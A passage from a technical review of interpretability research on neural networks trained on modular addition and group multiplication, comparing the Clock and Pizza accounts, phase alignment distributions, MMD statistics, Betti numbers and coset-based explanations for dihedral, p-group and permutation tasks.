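For f = 17 and n = 59, the step d is 7. Taking up to two steps in either direction from 26 gives the approximate coset {12, 19, 26, 33, 40}. A wave of frequency 17 that peaks at 26 has the value 0.99 at 19 and 33, and 0.98 at 12 and 40. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to these five numbers, whereas a neuron on an exact coset responds identically to every member.

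The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is a template for an algorithm. The network uses randomly chosen frequencies, and their number is proportional to log n. At each frequency, it has neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets that contain the answer. The output layer adds up these neurons' contributions, whereas the exact theorem intersects sets. The right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one near the peak at every frequency.

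McCracken and colleagues also prove that a simple neuron in the first layer activates on an approximate coset containing the correct answer, and that neurons in later layers activate on linear combinations of approximate cosets. This result is weaker than it sounds because the definition of an approximate coset lets k₁ and k₂ be as large as n, so the full set of numbers qualifies. McCracken and colleagues also note that every sinusoid satisfies the theorem.

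Individual neurons can also count against the correct answer. Suppose that, after remapping, both inputs are 13 steps past the values at which a neuron peaks. The neuron's preactivation is still positive, at 0.37, but the correct answer is 26 steps from the answer whose score it raises most. Its output weight for the correct answer is −0.93 times the maximum, so its activation lowers that answer's score. The approximate cosets describe the cluster's combined output better than they describe each neuron.

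The evidence for a link with exact cosets is mixed. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with n = 66, which has several factors, and every architecture favored frequencies that give exact cosets. But they report that networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that fit no coset, and they found no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency. For a prime n, little of the theorem applies beyond the idea of combining several incomplete answers.

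The resemblance to the exact theorem is closer in a language model. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes clusters of neurons in a Llama model that specialise in different parts of an addition. Some specialise in the remainder after division by 2 and others in the remainder after division by 5. As in the theorem, those two remainders together determine a number's last digit.

### How many frequencies are enough

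McCracken and colleagues estimate the number of frequencies from a simplified output. If m frequencies contribute equally, the score of the candidate k for the inputs a and b is

h(k) = Σ cos(2πfₗ(k − a − b)/n), summed over the m frequencies fₗ.

The right answer scores m. They draw the frequencies at random and ask how large m must be for every wrong answer to trail by more than δm, with probability at least ρ. Their condition is

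m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a required lead of 10% (δ = 0.1) and an even chance of success (ρ = 0.5), the second logarithm is ln 1 = 0. The numerator is 2 × 4.078 = 8.16 and the denominator is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447, so m must exceed 3.33, and four frequencies are enough. Because n enters only through its logarithm, n = 5,900 would need only eight.

McCracken and colleagues call this a theorem, but their derivation is heuristic. They treat each choice of m frequencies as a point in an m-dimensional cube and estimate the volume of the regions where some wrong answer comes too close. They approximate the cosine by a parabola, then simplify the volume formula with Stirling's approximation. For small m, their version of Stirling's approximation makes the requirement too strict. Without it, the same volume estimate gives a chance of success of about 77% for three frequencies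 and 94% for four.

The assumption that all frequencies contribute equally is more serious. It fits MLP-Concat, but in a network with a disc the strength of each frequency depends on the input pair. At full strength, the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 easily meet the 10% requirement, which is then a lead of 0.3. When the inputs differ by 26, the lead is only 0.07, which is less than 10% of even the right answer's reduced score. A network with a disc may therefore need more frequencies than the formula gives, or accompanying circles.

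In experiments, the number of frequencies does grow roughly as log n. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with n up to 4,999 and transformers with n up to 4,013, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. But the bound does not explain why trained networks use so few. MLPs with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, instead of a learned embedding, use all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

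### Betti numbers layer by layer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 random seeds for each model. They present the distributions as charts and describe the pattern without percentages:

| Architecture | First layer | Later hidden layers and logits |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | Mostly disc | Circle or disc |
| Attention 0.0 | Mostly disc | Circle or disc |
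| Attention 1.0 | Mostly disc | Circle or disc, with fewer discs than Attention 0.0 |
| MLP-Concat | Torus | Circle |

"Circle" here includes annuli. MLP-Concat goes straight from the torus to the circle, while in the other architectures a disc can persist through several layers before the hole becomes visible. The two transformers have nearly identical distributions.

The pattern fits the obstruction at the disc's centre. One ReLU layer leaves the signal for opposite inputs close to zero, so the hole is tiny. A second layer can steepen the function near the centre, and it also receives the clusters of other frequencies, which are strong where this cluster is weak. Attention 1.0 may have fewer discs because a few of its neurons have an extra wave in a + b, which is as strong for opposite inputs as for any others.

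Some networks still had a disc at the logits, where the hypothesis requires a hole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of these discs by hand and found that each one hid a small hole. If the rest do too, the charts undercount annuli at the logits, and the architectures agree more closely than the charts show.

However, a perfect Pizza disc in the first layer has an equally small gap at its center. Its innermost ring has 2.7% of the radius of the outer one, the same proportion that the pure Pizza formula gives at the logits. If a gap of this size counts as a hole, the first-layer discs should be called annuli too. Otherwise, some of the logit discs may be real discs.

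The hole's relative size is therefore more informative than its presence. The ratio of the inner radius to the outer one in each layer would show whether the hole widens on the way to the answer, and by how much. It would also distinguish a network that only reproduces the Pizza formula, where the ratio is 2.7%, from one that approaches a circle, where it nears 100%.

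## Comparing hundreds of trained networks

The shape of what a single trained network learns may depend on its random seed, so both sides of the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza also studied many networks. Zhong and colleagues gave each network two scores, based on how its logits respond to the inputs, and concluded that there are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which input pair each neuron responds to most, and concluded that networks with constant attention are nearly the same as networks with learned attention.

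### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues began with two trained transformers, Model A with constant attention and Model B with learned attention. The logit of the correct answer depended clearly on the difference between a and b in Model A, as the Pizza formula predicts, but not in Model B.

They then kept one circle of Model A's embedding at a time and compared all the resulting logits with the two formulas. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ only in the factor |cos((u − v)/2)|, the Clock formula would explain about 80% even for perfect Pizza logits, so the 75% is not a sign that Model A partly follows the Clock formula. They don't report this comparison for Model B, so the evidence that it follows the Clock formula is less direct.

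*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input, which confirms that it doubles the angle but does not explain how. They did trace the weights in a simpler network, which adds the embeddings and has two hidden layers. In that network, 44 neurons in the first hidden layer served one circle. Their combined contribution to one coordinate of the output closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the angle of the summed vector, so they produced the doubling that the Pizza requires.

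### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between Models A and B into two scores. Gradient symmetricity is based on the gradient of a logit, the list of rates at which the logit changes as each value of an embedding changes. Write g_a and g_b for the gradients of the logit of c with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The score is their average cosine similarity,

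s = average of (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|),

over a set of triples (a, b, c). It lies between −1 and 1. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples per network.

A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings scores exactly 1, because changing either embedding has the same effect. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes the Clock's gradients only as asymmetric, but its formula implies a score of 0. The two gradients point at the angles w − v and w − u, so their cosine similarity is cos(u − v), which averages to zero over all input pairs. Model A scored 0.994 and Model B 0.334, so Model B is far from a pure Pizza but isn't a pure Clock either.

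Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logits depend on the difference between the inputs:

q = (average over d of the standard deviation of the correct logits with b − a = d) / (standard deviation of all correct logits).

In a perfect Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so q is 0. In the trained networks, q was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Zhong and colleagues report that q is typically between 0 and 0.4 for the Pizza and between 0.4 and 1 for the Clock.

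The second range is loose, because the difference between the inputs can account for up to 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is 28% for Model B but 84% for a network at the boundary of 0.4. The score is also undefined for a perfect Clock, whose correct logits are all equal, because both standard deviations are zero. In a real network, a high q means that the correct logits vary mainly for reasons other than the difference. In Model B, they varied with a + b when only one circle was left. Zhong and colleagues had not expected this and attributed it to an imperfect final step.

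They treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for the Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as a reason to rule out the Clock, but neither score can confirm that a network uses the Clock.

### The transition between the two

Zhong and colleagues next trained one-layer transformers with attention rates drawn at random between 0 (constant attention) and 1 (learned attention). In one experiment, every embedding had 128 values. In another, the embedding width ranged from 32 to 512, and the MLP had four times as many neurons as the embedding had values. They trained each network on 80% of the input pairs and kept it only if it answered all the remaining pairs correctly.

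At low attention rates most networks had the scores of a Pizza, and at high rates those of a Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention proportion remains a single number. They followed the trend to a width of 1,024 and, after several tries, obtained a network that was a Pizza by their definition even with fully learned attention (s = 0.995, q = 0.156).

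The transition persisted when Zhong and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, gave a and b separate embedding tables, or added an equals sign to the input. But it may not be a clean switch, as they think networks near the boundary could use some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

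These scores describe a minority of the trained networks, because Zhong and colleagues excluded every network whose embedding failed a test of circularity. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test requires the first four principal components of the embedding to be, on average, at least 99.5% a wave of one frequency. It probably rejects some ordinary circles, because PCA can mix two circles of nearly the same size, and a component that mixes two frequencies equally scores only 50%.

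### Phase alignment distributions

In the simple neuron model, the phases of a cluster's neurons determine its shape in the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore compare architectures by their phases, using what they call a phase alignment distribution (PAD). Each sample from an architecture's PAD takes three steps:

1. Train a network from a new random seed.
2. Pick one of its neurons at random.
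3. Record the input pair (a, b) that activates this neuron most.

A simple neuron peaks where u = −φL and v = −φR, so the location of the peak gives both phases, to the nearest input. Neurons with equal phases peak on the line a = b. If the phases are independent, the peaks spread over the whole grid of input pairs.

Noise can shift a peak, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also estimate the phases from a neuron's centre of mass. They place each input a at an angle θ(a) and add up the vectors

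S_a = Σ |x(a, b)| (cos θ(a), sin θ(a))

over all input pairs, where x is the preactivation. The direction of S_a gives the neuron's position for a, and a similar sum gives its position for b.

As printed, this formula does not recover the phases of a perfect simple neuron. The neuron's trough is as deep as its peak is high, so the absolute value gives them equal weight, and they cancel because they lie half a turn apart on each circle. Weighting by the activation after the ReLU would avoid this, as would a positive bias. The formula also sets θ(a) to 2πda/n, where d is the modular inverse of f, when it should be 2πfa/n. For a neuron of frequency 17, the sum therefore uses a wave of frequency 7.

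The published plots cannot show whether the code contains these errors. MLP-Add lands on the line a = b, as it should, but any formula symmetric in a and b would put it there. The results from the peaks are therefore safer to rely on.

The peaks are also harder to interpret because the definition of a PAD does not mention remapping. Without remapping, two phases that differ by one step of the circle (6.1°) put the peak seven places away from the line a = b at frequency 17, but only one place away at frequency 1. A slight misalignment can therefore look large, although perfect alignment looks the same at every frequency.

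Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also reduce each point to one number, its torus distance from the line a = b. This is the smaller of |a − b| and n − |a − b|, since the grid wraps around. With n = 59, the pair (57, 2) has a torus distance of 4. If the phases were independent and evenly spread, the average distance would be 14.7.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two architectures' distributions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how close two points are. Theirs is exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance between the points. The kernel is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the bandwidth σ. For two distributions P and Q,

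MMD² = (average kernel within P) + (average kernel within Q) − 2 × (average kernel between P and Q).

If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If each is concentrated at one point and the two points are far apart, MMD² approaches its maximum of 2, so the MMD can't exceed about 1.41.

The table gives the MMD for every pair of architectures, with each neuron's position taken from its peak or from its centre of mass:

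| Pair | PAD (peak) | PAD (centre) | Torus distance (peak) | Torus distance (centre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 0.0 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.303 | 0.773 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 1.0 | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.389 | 0.752 |
| Attention 1.0 and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.570 | 0.639 |
| Attention 0.0 and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.632 | 0.702 |
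| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.951 | 0.915 |

In every column, the two transformers are the closest pair, and MLP-Add and MLP-Concat are the furthest apart. This is good evidence that the phases in the two transformers are distributed in much the same way.

The evidence is weaker for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim that both transformers are also "very similar to MLP-Add". In the last column, each transformer is further from MLP-Add than from MLP-Concat. One possible reason is that MLP-Add's torus distances are exactly zero, and the peak method rounds a transformer's small misalignments to zero too, while the centre of mass keeps them as fractions. Elsewhere in the preprint, the researchers conclude that the attention transformers are "far from vector addition".

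The preprint also reports some details of the study inconsistently, though none of the discrepancies changes which pair of architectures is closest. A figure caption gives the MMD between the transformers' PADs as 0.0237 for peaks and 0.0181 for centres, while the table in the appendix has 0.0338 and 0.0210. The published ICLR version by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still gives the caption's figures, according to its Paper Notes summary. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but the appendix has 703 of each, or 2,812. The larger number is more likely, because 703 does not divide evenly by four. The networks have 1,024 neurons per layer in one appendix and 512 in another.

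### What the MMD values can support

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested each difference by pooling the points from two architectures, shuffling the labels many times and counting how often the shuffled MMD was at least as large as the real one. Every difference was significant at the 1% level, including those between the transformers, but with 20,000 points from each architecture, even a tiny difference would be significant. The claim that the transformers are nearly the same therefore rests on the size of the MMD, not on the p-values.

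The test also treats neurons from one network as independent. The definition of a PAD takes one neuron per network, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded every neuron and sampled from the whole collection. With 703 networks per architecture, a sample of 20,000 neurons includes about 28 from each network, and neurons from the same network share an embedding table and any attention layer. If the correlation between neurons in a network were only 0.1, 20,000 of them would estimate an average about as precisely as 5,300 independent ones. Shuffling whole networks instead of individual neurons would correct for this.

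That mistake exaggerates significance, so it doesn't undermine the claim of similarity. The weakest result, a p-value of 0.0084 for the transformers' centres, might not be significant in a corrected test. But failing to detect a difference would not show that the two are the same. Showing that requires a baseline for the MMD, which a researcher could get by splitting the networks of one architecture into two random halves and measuring the MMD between them. The baseline would show how much of the 0.034 would arise without any change of architecture.

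The rows of the table are hard to compare because the bandwidth σ differs from pair to pair. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues set it to the median distance between the pooled points. If two distributions are each concentrated at a single point, a distance D apart, the MMD is 0.89 with σ = D and 0.33 with σ = 3D. The order of the rows may therefore be meaningful where the gaps are large, but the ratios between values are not. The verbal labels don't help either, since the researchers call 0.2078 a moderate difference in one table and 0.2109 a strong one in the next.

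A wide kernel also blurs small departures from the line a = b. This may be why the MMD between MLP-Add and Attention 0.0 rises from 0.097 to 0.303 when the comparison uses only the distance from that line.

The transformers also differ in their training settings. Attention 1.0 had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of Attention 0.0, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. Using the same settings for both might move them closer together or further apart.

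### The older scores measured again

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' scores, and computed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 triples instead of a sample. They describe each network by the average and the standard deviation of each score, and give these values for the MMD:

| Pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
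| MLP-Add and Attention 0.0 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 1.0 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Attention 1.0 and MLP-Concat | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Attention 0.0 and MLP-Concat | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 1.347 | 1.249 |

They conclude that the two transformers are very close under all metrics. The transformers are the closest pair on both scores, but 0.775 is more than half the maximum, which is hardly very close. This comparison also avoids the problem with dependent neurons, because each network supplies a single point.

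The distributions overlap, so neither score always identifies a network's architecture. Zhong and colleagues designed the scores to separate algorithms rather than architectures, and had found the Pizza algorithm in a network with learned attention, so they would expect some overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the scores as designed to separate the two architectures, and present the overlap as a failure.

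A better objection is that the scores only show whether the phases φL and φR differ. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat have scores near opposite extremes, although neither can multiply a by b before its first ReLU. In the simple neuron model, if the phases are independent and evenly spread, a torus followed by one ReLU layer gives the same cosine similarity as a Clock, cos(u − v), and the same average of zero. Low gradient symmetricity therefore does not prove that attention has multiplied the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had noticed something similar in a network that places the embeddings side by side. Its distance irrelevance was very high, and its logits resembled a Clock's but did not match them. They left this for later study.

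Unequal phases do not explain Model B's scores, however. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found an almost perfect disc in its first-layer cluster of frequency 21, so the phases there must be nearly equal. If phases were all that mattered, Model B should score close to MLP-Add, with a gradient symmetricity near 1, but it scored 0.334. Its high distance irrelevance could in principle come from several circles, each compensating for pairs on which the others are weak, but its accuracy was independent of a − b even with only one circle left.

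Something outside that cluster must be responsible. It could be the clusters of other frequencies, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not plot, or the direct path from attention to the logits. Holding that path at its average value and recalculating both scores would help show which. If Model B then scored like a Pizza, the direct path would be what makes it look like a Clock.

### Same shape, same algorithm, same solution

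The best-supported claim is that the two transformers have the same first-layer shape. The principal components, the similarity to an ideal disc and the PADs all support it, although they come from networks with n = 59 and the PADs cover only one hidden layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also cite the Clock cluster's stronger response near the line a = b, which they describe as the feature that was supposed to define the Pizza. But Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by a pattern in the logits, and a cluster can respond unevenly without the whole network's logits doing so.

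Whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes, and at a coarse level they do. McCracken and colleagues found that Models A and B both combine approximate cosets from a few frequencies, and they describe the Pizza's neurons as doing so "despite their low level differences with clocks". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in a workshop abstract that both architectures have first-order "Pizza" neurons in the first layer and second-order "Clock" interactions in later layers and the logits. The number of frequencies also grows with log n at nearly the same rate in both.

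Zhong and colleagues deliberately chose a finer description. They prove that any weighted sum of first-order waves that treats the two angles alike must contain the factor cos((u − v)/2), so they define the Pizza by the trace this factor leaves in the output, whatever circuit produces it. Models A and B still differ by that definition, and the study of phases does not change this.

Researchers also disagree about where a Clock multiplies its inputs. Zhong and colleagues say that attention does the multiplication, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* attributes it to the MLP. A disc before the first ReLU is strong evidence against a Clock in which attention does all the multiplying, but no evidence against one in which the MLP does.

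Most broadly, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all these networks find one universal solution, recovering either a universal manifold, here the torus, or a linear projection of it. For every architecture except Attention 1.0, this must be true once the embeddings are circular, because only linear maps come before the first ReLU. The informative findings are that training produces circular embeddings, and that learned attention stays close to linear even though it doesn't have to.

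The study of phases does not address networks without circular embeddings, which are a separate challenge to universality. Zhong and colleagues' test probably overstates how common these networks are, but their plots show that some exist. The cluster method has removed one counterexample to universality, but these networks remain another until someone explains them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say only that universality is likely to hold in modular addition, and they call the restriction to this one task a notable limitation.

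Research from 2026 remains divided. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, while *Attacking the Representation Manifold* takes the common map from torus to circle as its starting point. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Comparing layers without knowing the frequencies

Only neurons that follow waves have phases. Other methods compare two networks using only the distances between their activations on the same inputs, so they work for any task.

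*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced RTD, a method for comparing two networks. It starts from a table of distances between inputs for each network, with the two tables rescaled to a similar size. At each scale ε, it builds a graph that joins inputs within ε of each other in the first network, and a larger graph that joins inputs within ε in either network. The larger graph may connect groups of inputs that are separate in the first graph, or contain a loop that the first graph lacks. RTD adds up the ranges of ε over which these differences last, repeats the calculation with the networks swapped, and averages the two results.

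RTD matches the networks input by input, so it distinguishes a circle arranged by a − b from one arranged by a + b, which Betti numbers cannot do. Barannikov and colleagues used RTD to follow how representations change during training. Later researchers built it into the training of autoencoders, networks that compress data, so that the compressed version keeps the shape of the original.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, adapted representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. The original method correlates the two tables of distances directly. Their topological version first sets every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1, and rescales those in between. This discards the small distances, where noise matters most, and the exact size of the large ones, but preserves which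 inputs are neighbours. In tests on brain recordings and artificial networks, the thresholded tables were robust to noise and to differences between individuals, and could still be used to tell brain regions and network layers apart.

Neither method would be a simple replacement for PADs in modular addition. With n = 59, frequency 17 puts the inputs 0 and 7 just 6° apart on the circle, while frequency 3 puts them 128° apart. Two networks with perfect discs at these frequencies have the same shape but place different inputs next to each other, so both methods would give a large difference. Remapping the inputs removes this difference but requires knowing the frequencies. Without them, a researcher would have to try every relabelling that preserves addition and keep the closest match. For n = 59, there are only 58 relabellings to try.

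## Networks trained on other algebraic operations

Discrete logarithms turn modular multiplication into addition, but this additive structure is easy to miss. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites an earlier experiment on modular polynomials, including multiplication, in which the learned spectrum appeared to use all frequencies. Groups in which the order of the inputs matters are a harder test, because no relabelling can turn their operation into addition. Networks trained on these groups still develop clusters of neurons, but researchers disagree about what the clusters compute and have examined the clusters' shape in only some of the work.

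### The symmetries of a square

Eight movements carry a square onto itself: four rotations, including the one that does nothing, and four flips. They form a group in which the product ab means b followed by a. The corners are numbered 1 to 4 anticlockwise, and each place has the number of the corner that starts there. If r is the anticlockwise quarter turn and s is the flip that leaves the corner in place 1 where it is and swaps the corners in places 2 and 4, then rs takes corner 1 to place 2 but sr takes it to place 4, so the order matters.

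A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as {e, s}, where e is the movement that does nothing. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. Multiplying {e, s} by r on the left gives {r, rs}, the two movements that take corner 1 to place 2. Multiplying on the right gives {r, sr}, the two that take corner 4 to place 1. For the subgroup of rotations, multiplying on either side gives the same cosets, which are the rotations and the flips. Such a subgroup is called normal, and its cosets form a group of their own.

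A Cayley graph has one point for each element of a group, and lines joining each element to the results of multiplying it by a few chosen elements. With r and s as the chosen elements, the Cayley graph of the square's symmetry group is two rings of four points joined by four rungs, like the edges of a cube. The cyclic group's graph is a single ring. McCracken and colleagues had already described frequencies using this ring, where a neuron's frequency sets the step between neighbours and an approximate coset is a stretch of the ring.

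In algebra, a representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their product. For the symmetries of the square, the rotation r sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x) and the flip s sends it to (y, x), and these two generate eight 2 × 2 matrices. This representation is irreducible, because no line through the centre maps to itself under all eight. A simpler irreducible representation assigns 1 to every rotation and −1 to every flip. In a cyclic group, each frequency f gives an irreducible representation in which the element a rotates the plane by 2πfa/n. Sorting neurons by frequency therefore also sorts them by irreducible representation.

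### Dihedral groups

The 2n symmetries of a regular polygon with n sides form a dihedral group. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers MLPs and transformers. The researchers clustered neurons that respond similarly to the inputs. They report that every cluster corresponds to a Cayley graph, and that a network needs only a logarithmic number of clusters. With n = 59, the group has 29 irreducible representations made of 2 × 2 matrices, so a network could in principle use many more clusters.

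They describe the algorithm at three levels. Single neurons respond on exact or approximate cosets, each cluster computes a class that contains the answer, and the logits add up the clusters' results. An earlier workshop paper by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, reported the coset pattern in the preactivations of MLPs and plotted the manifolds.

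Researchers can cluster neurons by similarity without knowing the task's natural waves. The similarity measure has to ignore phase, because two neurons that follow cos θ and sin θ belong to one cluster but have zero correlation over a full turn.

A Cayley graph records which elements are neighbours but does not fully describe a shape. A short calculation suggests that persistent homology should find four separate tori. The calculation assumes that each preactivation is a function of a plus a function of b, both built from one irreducible representation of 2 × 2 matrices. The rotation matrices form a circle in the four-dimensional space of such matrices, and the flip matrices form a second circle in a perpendicular plane. Each input pair then lies on one of the four tori, depending on whether a and b are rotations or flips. If the cluster has enough varied neurons to keep all eight dimensions,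 its Betti numbers should be (4, 8, 4) instead of the single torus's (1, 2, 1).

He et al. prove the assumption of one irreducible representation per neuron for any finite group in their two-layer squaring networks. A neuron's response to a is then a weighted sum of the entries of a's matrix, and they show that the weights form a rank-one matrix. For a dihedral group, this means that the neuron's wave over the rotations has the same amplitude as its wave over the flips. The theorem concerns individual neurons, so it doesn't determine a cluster's shape, which also depends on how the neurons differ.

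### Elementary p-groups

An element of an elementary p-group is a list of numbers, and the operation adds two lists entry by entry modulo a prime p. For example, with p = 5 and two numbers per list, (1, 4) + (3, 3) = (4, 2). The order of the inputs doesn't matter, but the group is not cyclic. Its subgroups give it exact cosets, whereas a cyclic group of prime order has only approximate ones.

A wave on this group has one frequency for each entry. A wave with frequencies 1 and 2 depends only on x₁ + 2x₂ modulo 5, so it takes the same value on all five lists that share this remainder, and those five lists form a coset. Each such wave reduces the task to addition modulo 5. For example, the inputs (1, 4) and (3, 3) both have remainder 4, and 4 + 4 is 3 modulo 5, which is the remainder of the answer (4, 2). A second wave, with frequencies 1 and 0, gives the first entry of the answer, 4. Only (4,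 2) matches both remainders.

McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, call this scheme the multidimensional Chinese remainder theorem. They found that neurons respond only on coset structures and that the learned representations are tori in four dimensions. This is most likely the same torus as in MLP-Concat, with one circle for a's remainder and one for b's. In the example with p = 5, it would have 25 distinct points, each shared by 25 of the 625 input pairs.

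They also report that neurons organise their activation strength by the Lee metric. This distance counts steps the shorter way round, so modulo 5 the numbers 1 and 4 are two steps apart, and for lists it adds up the distances between corresponding entries. A neuron that follows a single wave fits this pattern in its own remainder. With frequency 1 and p = 5, its wave has the values 1, 0.31 and −0.81 at zero, one and two steps from the peak. For such neurons, this pattern is mostly another description of a cosine's shape, so it is weak evidence for anything more.

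### Permutation groups: matrices or cosets

The dispute over what clusters compute began with the group S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda analyzed an MLP with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for the two elements being multiplied, a and b. In their account, the embeddings hold the matrices that represent a and b, and the ReLU layer multiplies them. The output scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest for the identity, the rearrangement that moves nothing, and abc⁻¹ is the identity only when c = ab.

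The network used two of the six nontrivial irreducible representations. The sign representation is 1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, whose trace is the number of objects left in place, minus 1. Under it, a candidate c therefore scores the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. A single swap also reverses the sign, so the sign representation lowers the scores of these wrong answers. In the proportions this network used, adding it raises the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

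The traces of the standard and sign representations had correlations of 0.767 and 0.509 with the logits, and together explained 84.8% of their variance. The embeddings had rank 17, equal to 4² + 1², out of a possible 120. The neurons also clustered by irreducible representation, which shows which neurons belong together but not what shape they form. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that the two traces explain, the test loss fell by 70%. They also write that removing the remaining 15% leaves the loss unchanged, but this appears to be the same operation, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

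In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied similar networks on S5 and on S6, which has 720 elements. They concluded that the neurons test which coset the answer lies in. For example, a simplified neuron for S5 could assign the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 to the five places. It takes the value of the place where b puts object 1 and subtracts the value of the place from which a moves an object to place 2. The result is zero exactly when ab sends object 1 to place 2. The 24 rearrangements that do this form a coset.

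A partner neuron with the opposite signs lets the ReLU layer compute the absolute value. Whenever that value is above zero, the output weights lower the scores of all 24 candidates in the coset. There is one such test for each of the 25 combinations of object and place, and only the right answer's score is never lowered. Although no step multiplies matrices, the scores still correlate with the standard trace, because that trace also counts the objects on which c and ab agree. The logit correlations therefore can't show which account is correct.

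The two accounts coincide for this neuron. The value of the place where b puts object 1 is a weighted sum of the entries of b's standard matrix, and the weights have rank one, as in He and colleagues' theorem. The accounts disagree about which weights a network learns. Most rank-one weights give a response that varies within every coset larger than a single element. A coset test requires one side of the weight matrix to point in one of a few special directions, here the five that correspond to single objects. As stated, the theorem does not restrict the directions, so this part of the coset account has to be established by measurement.

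Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal experiments, deleting parts of the network and exchanging activations between inputs. These experiments are more informative than showing that a coset can be decoded from the activations. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), for example, describes probing MLPs and transformers trained on cyclic, dihedral and symmetric groups for traces of subgroups, which were not labelled in training. Such traces are interesting, but they wouldn't settle the dispute, because membership of a coset is always a weighted sum of entries from the matrices of irreducible representations. A network that stores those matrices therefore also makes cosets decodable.

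Wu and colleagues, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), followed up both papers with a more complete explanation, which they present as a step towards unifying the two. To check it formally, they wrote a program that uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A wrong or incomplete explanation tends to give a poor bound, because the program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out.

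For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it applies only to those individual networks. The others may work differently, or the explanation may also be right for them and the bound too loose to confirm it.

### A dodecahedron in a recurrent network

The clearest shape in a group without useful normal subgroups comes from a different task, reporting the running product of a sequence of group elements. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks on this task. One of their groups was A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects, which has the same structure as the group of 60 rotations of a dodecahedron. Three of those rotations keep a given vertex in place. These form a subgroup with 20 cosets, one for each vertex.

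In recurrent networks, which update a hidden state after each input, Zhang and Li averaged the hidden states belonging to each coset. In some cases, the 20 averages formed an approximate dodecahedron in a three-dimensional subspace. They then swapped the part of the hidden state in this subspace between two sequences and gave both the same further inputs. The later predictions matched the swapped-in coset, so the network uses the subspace.

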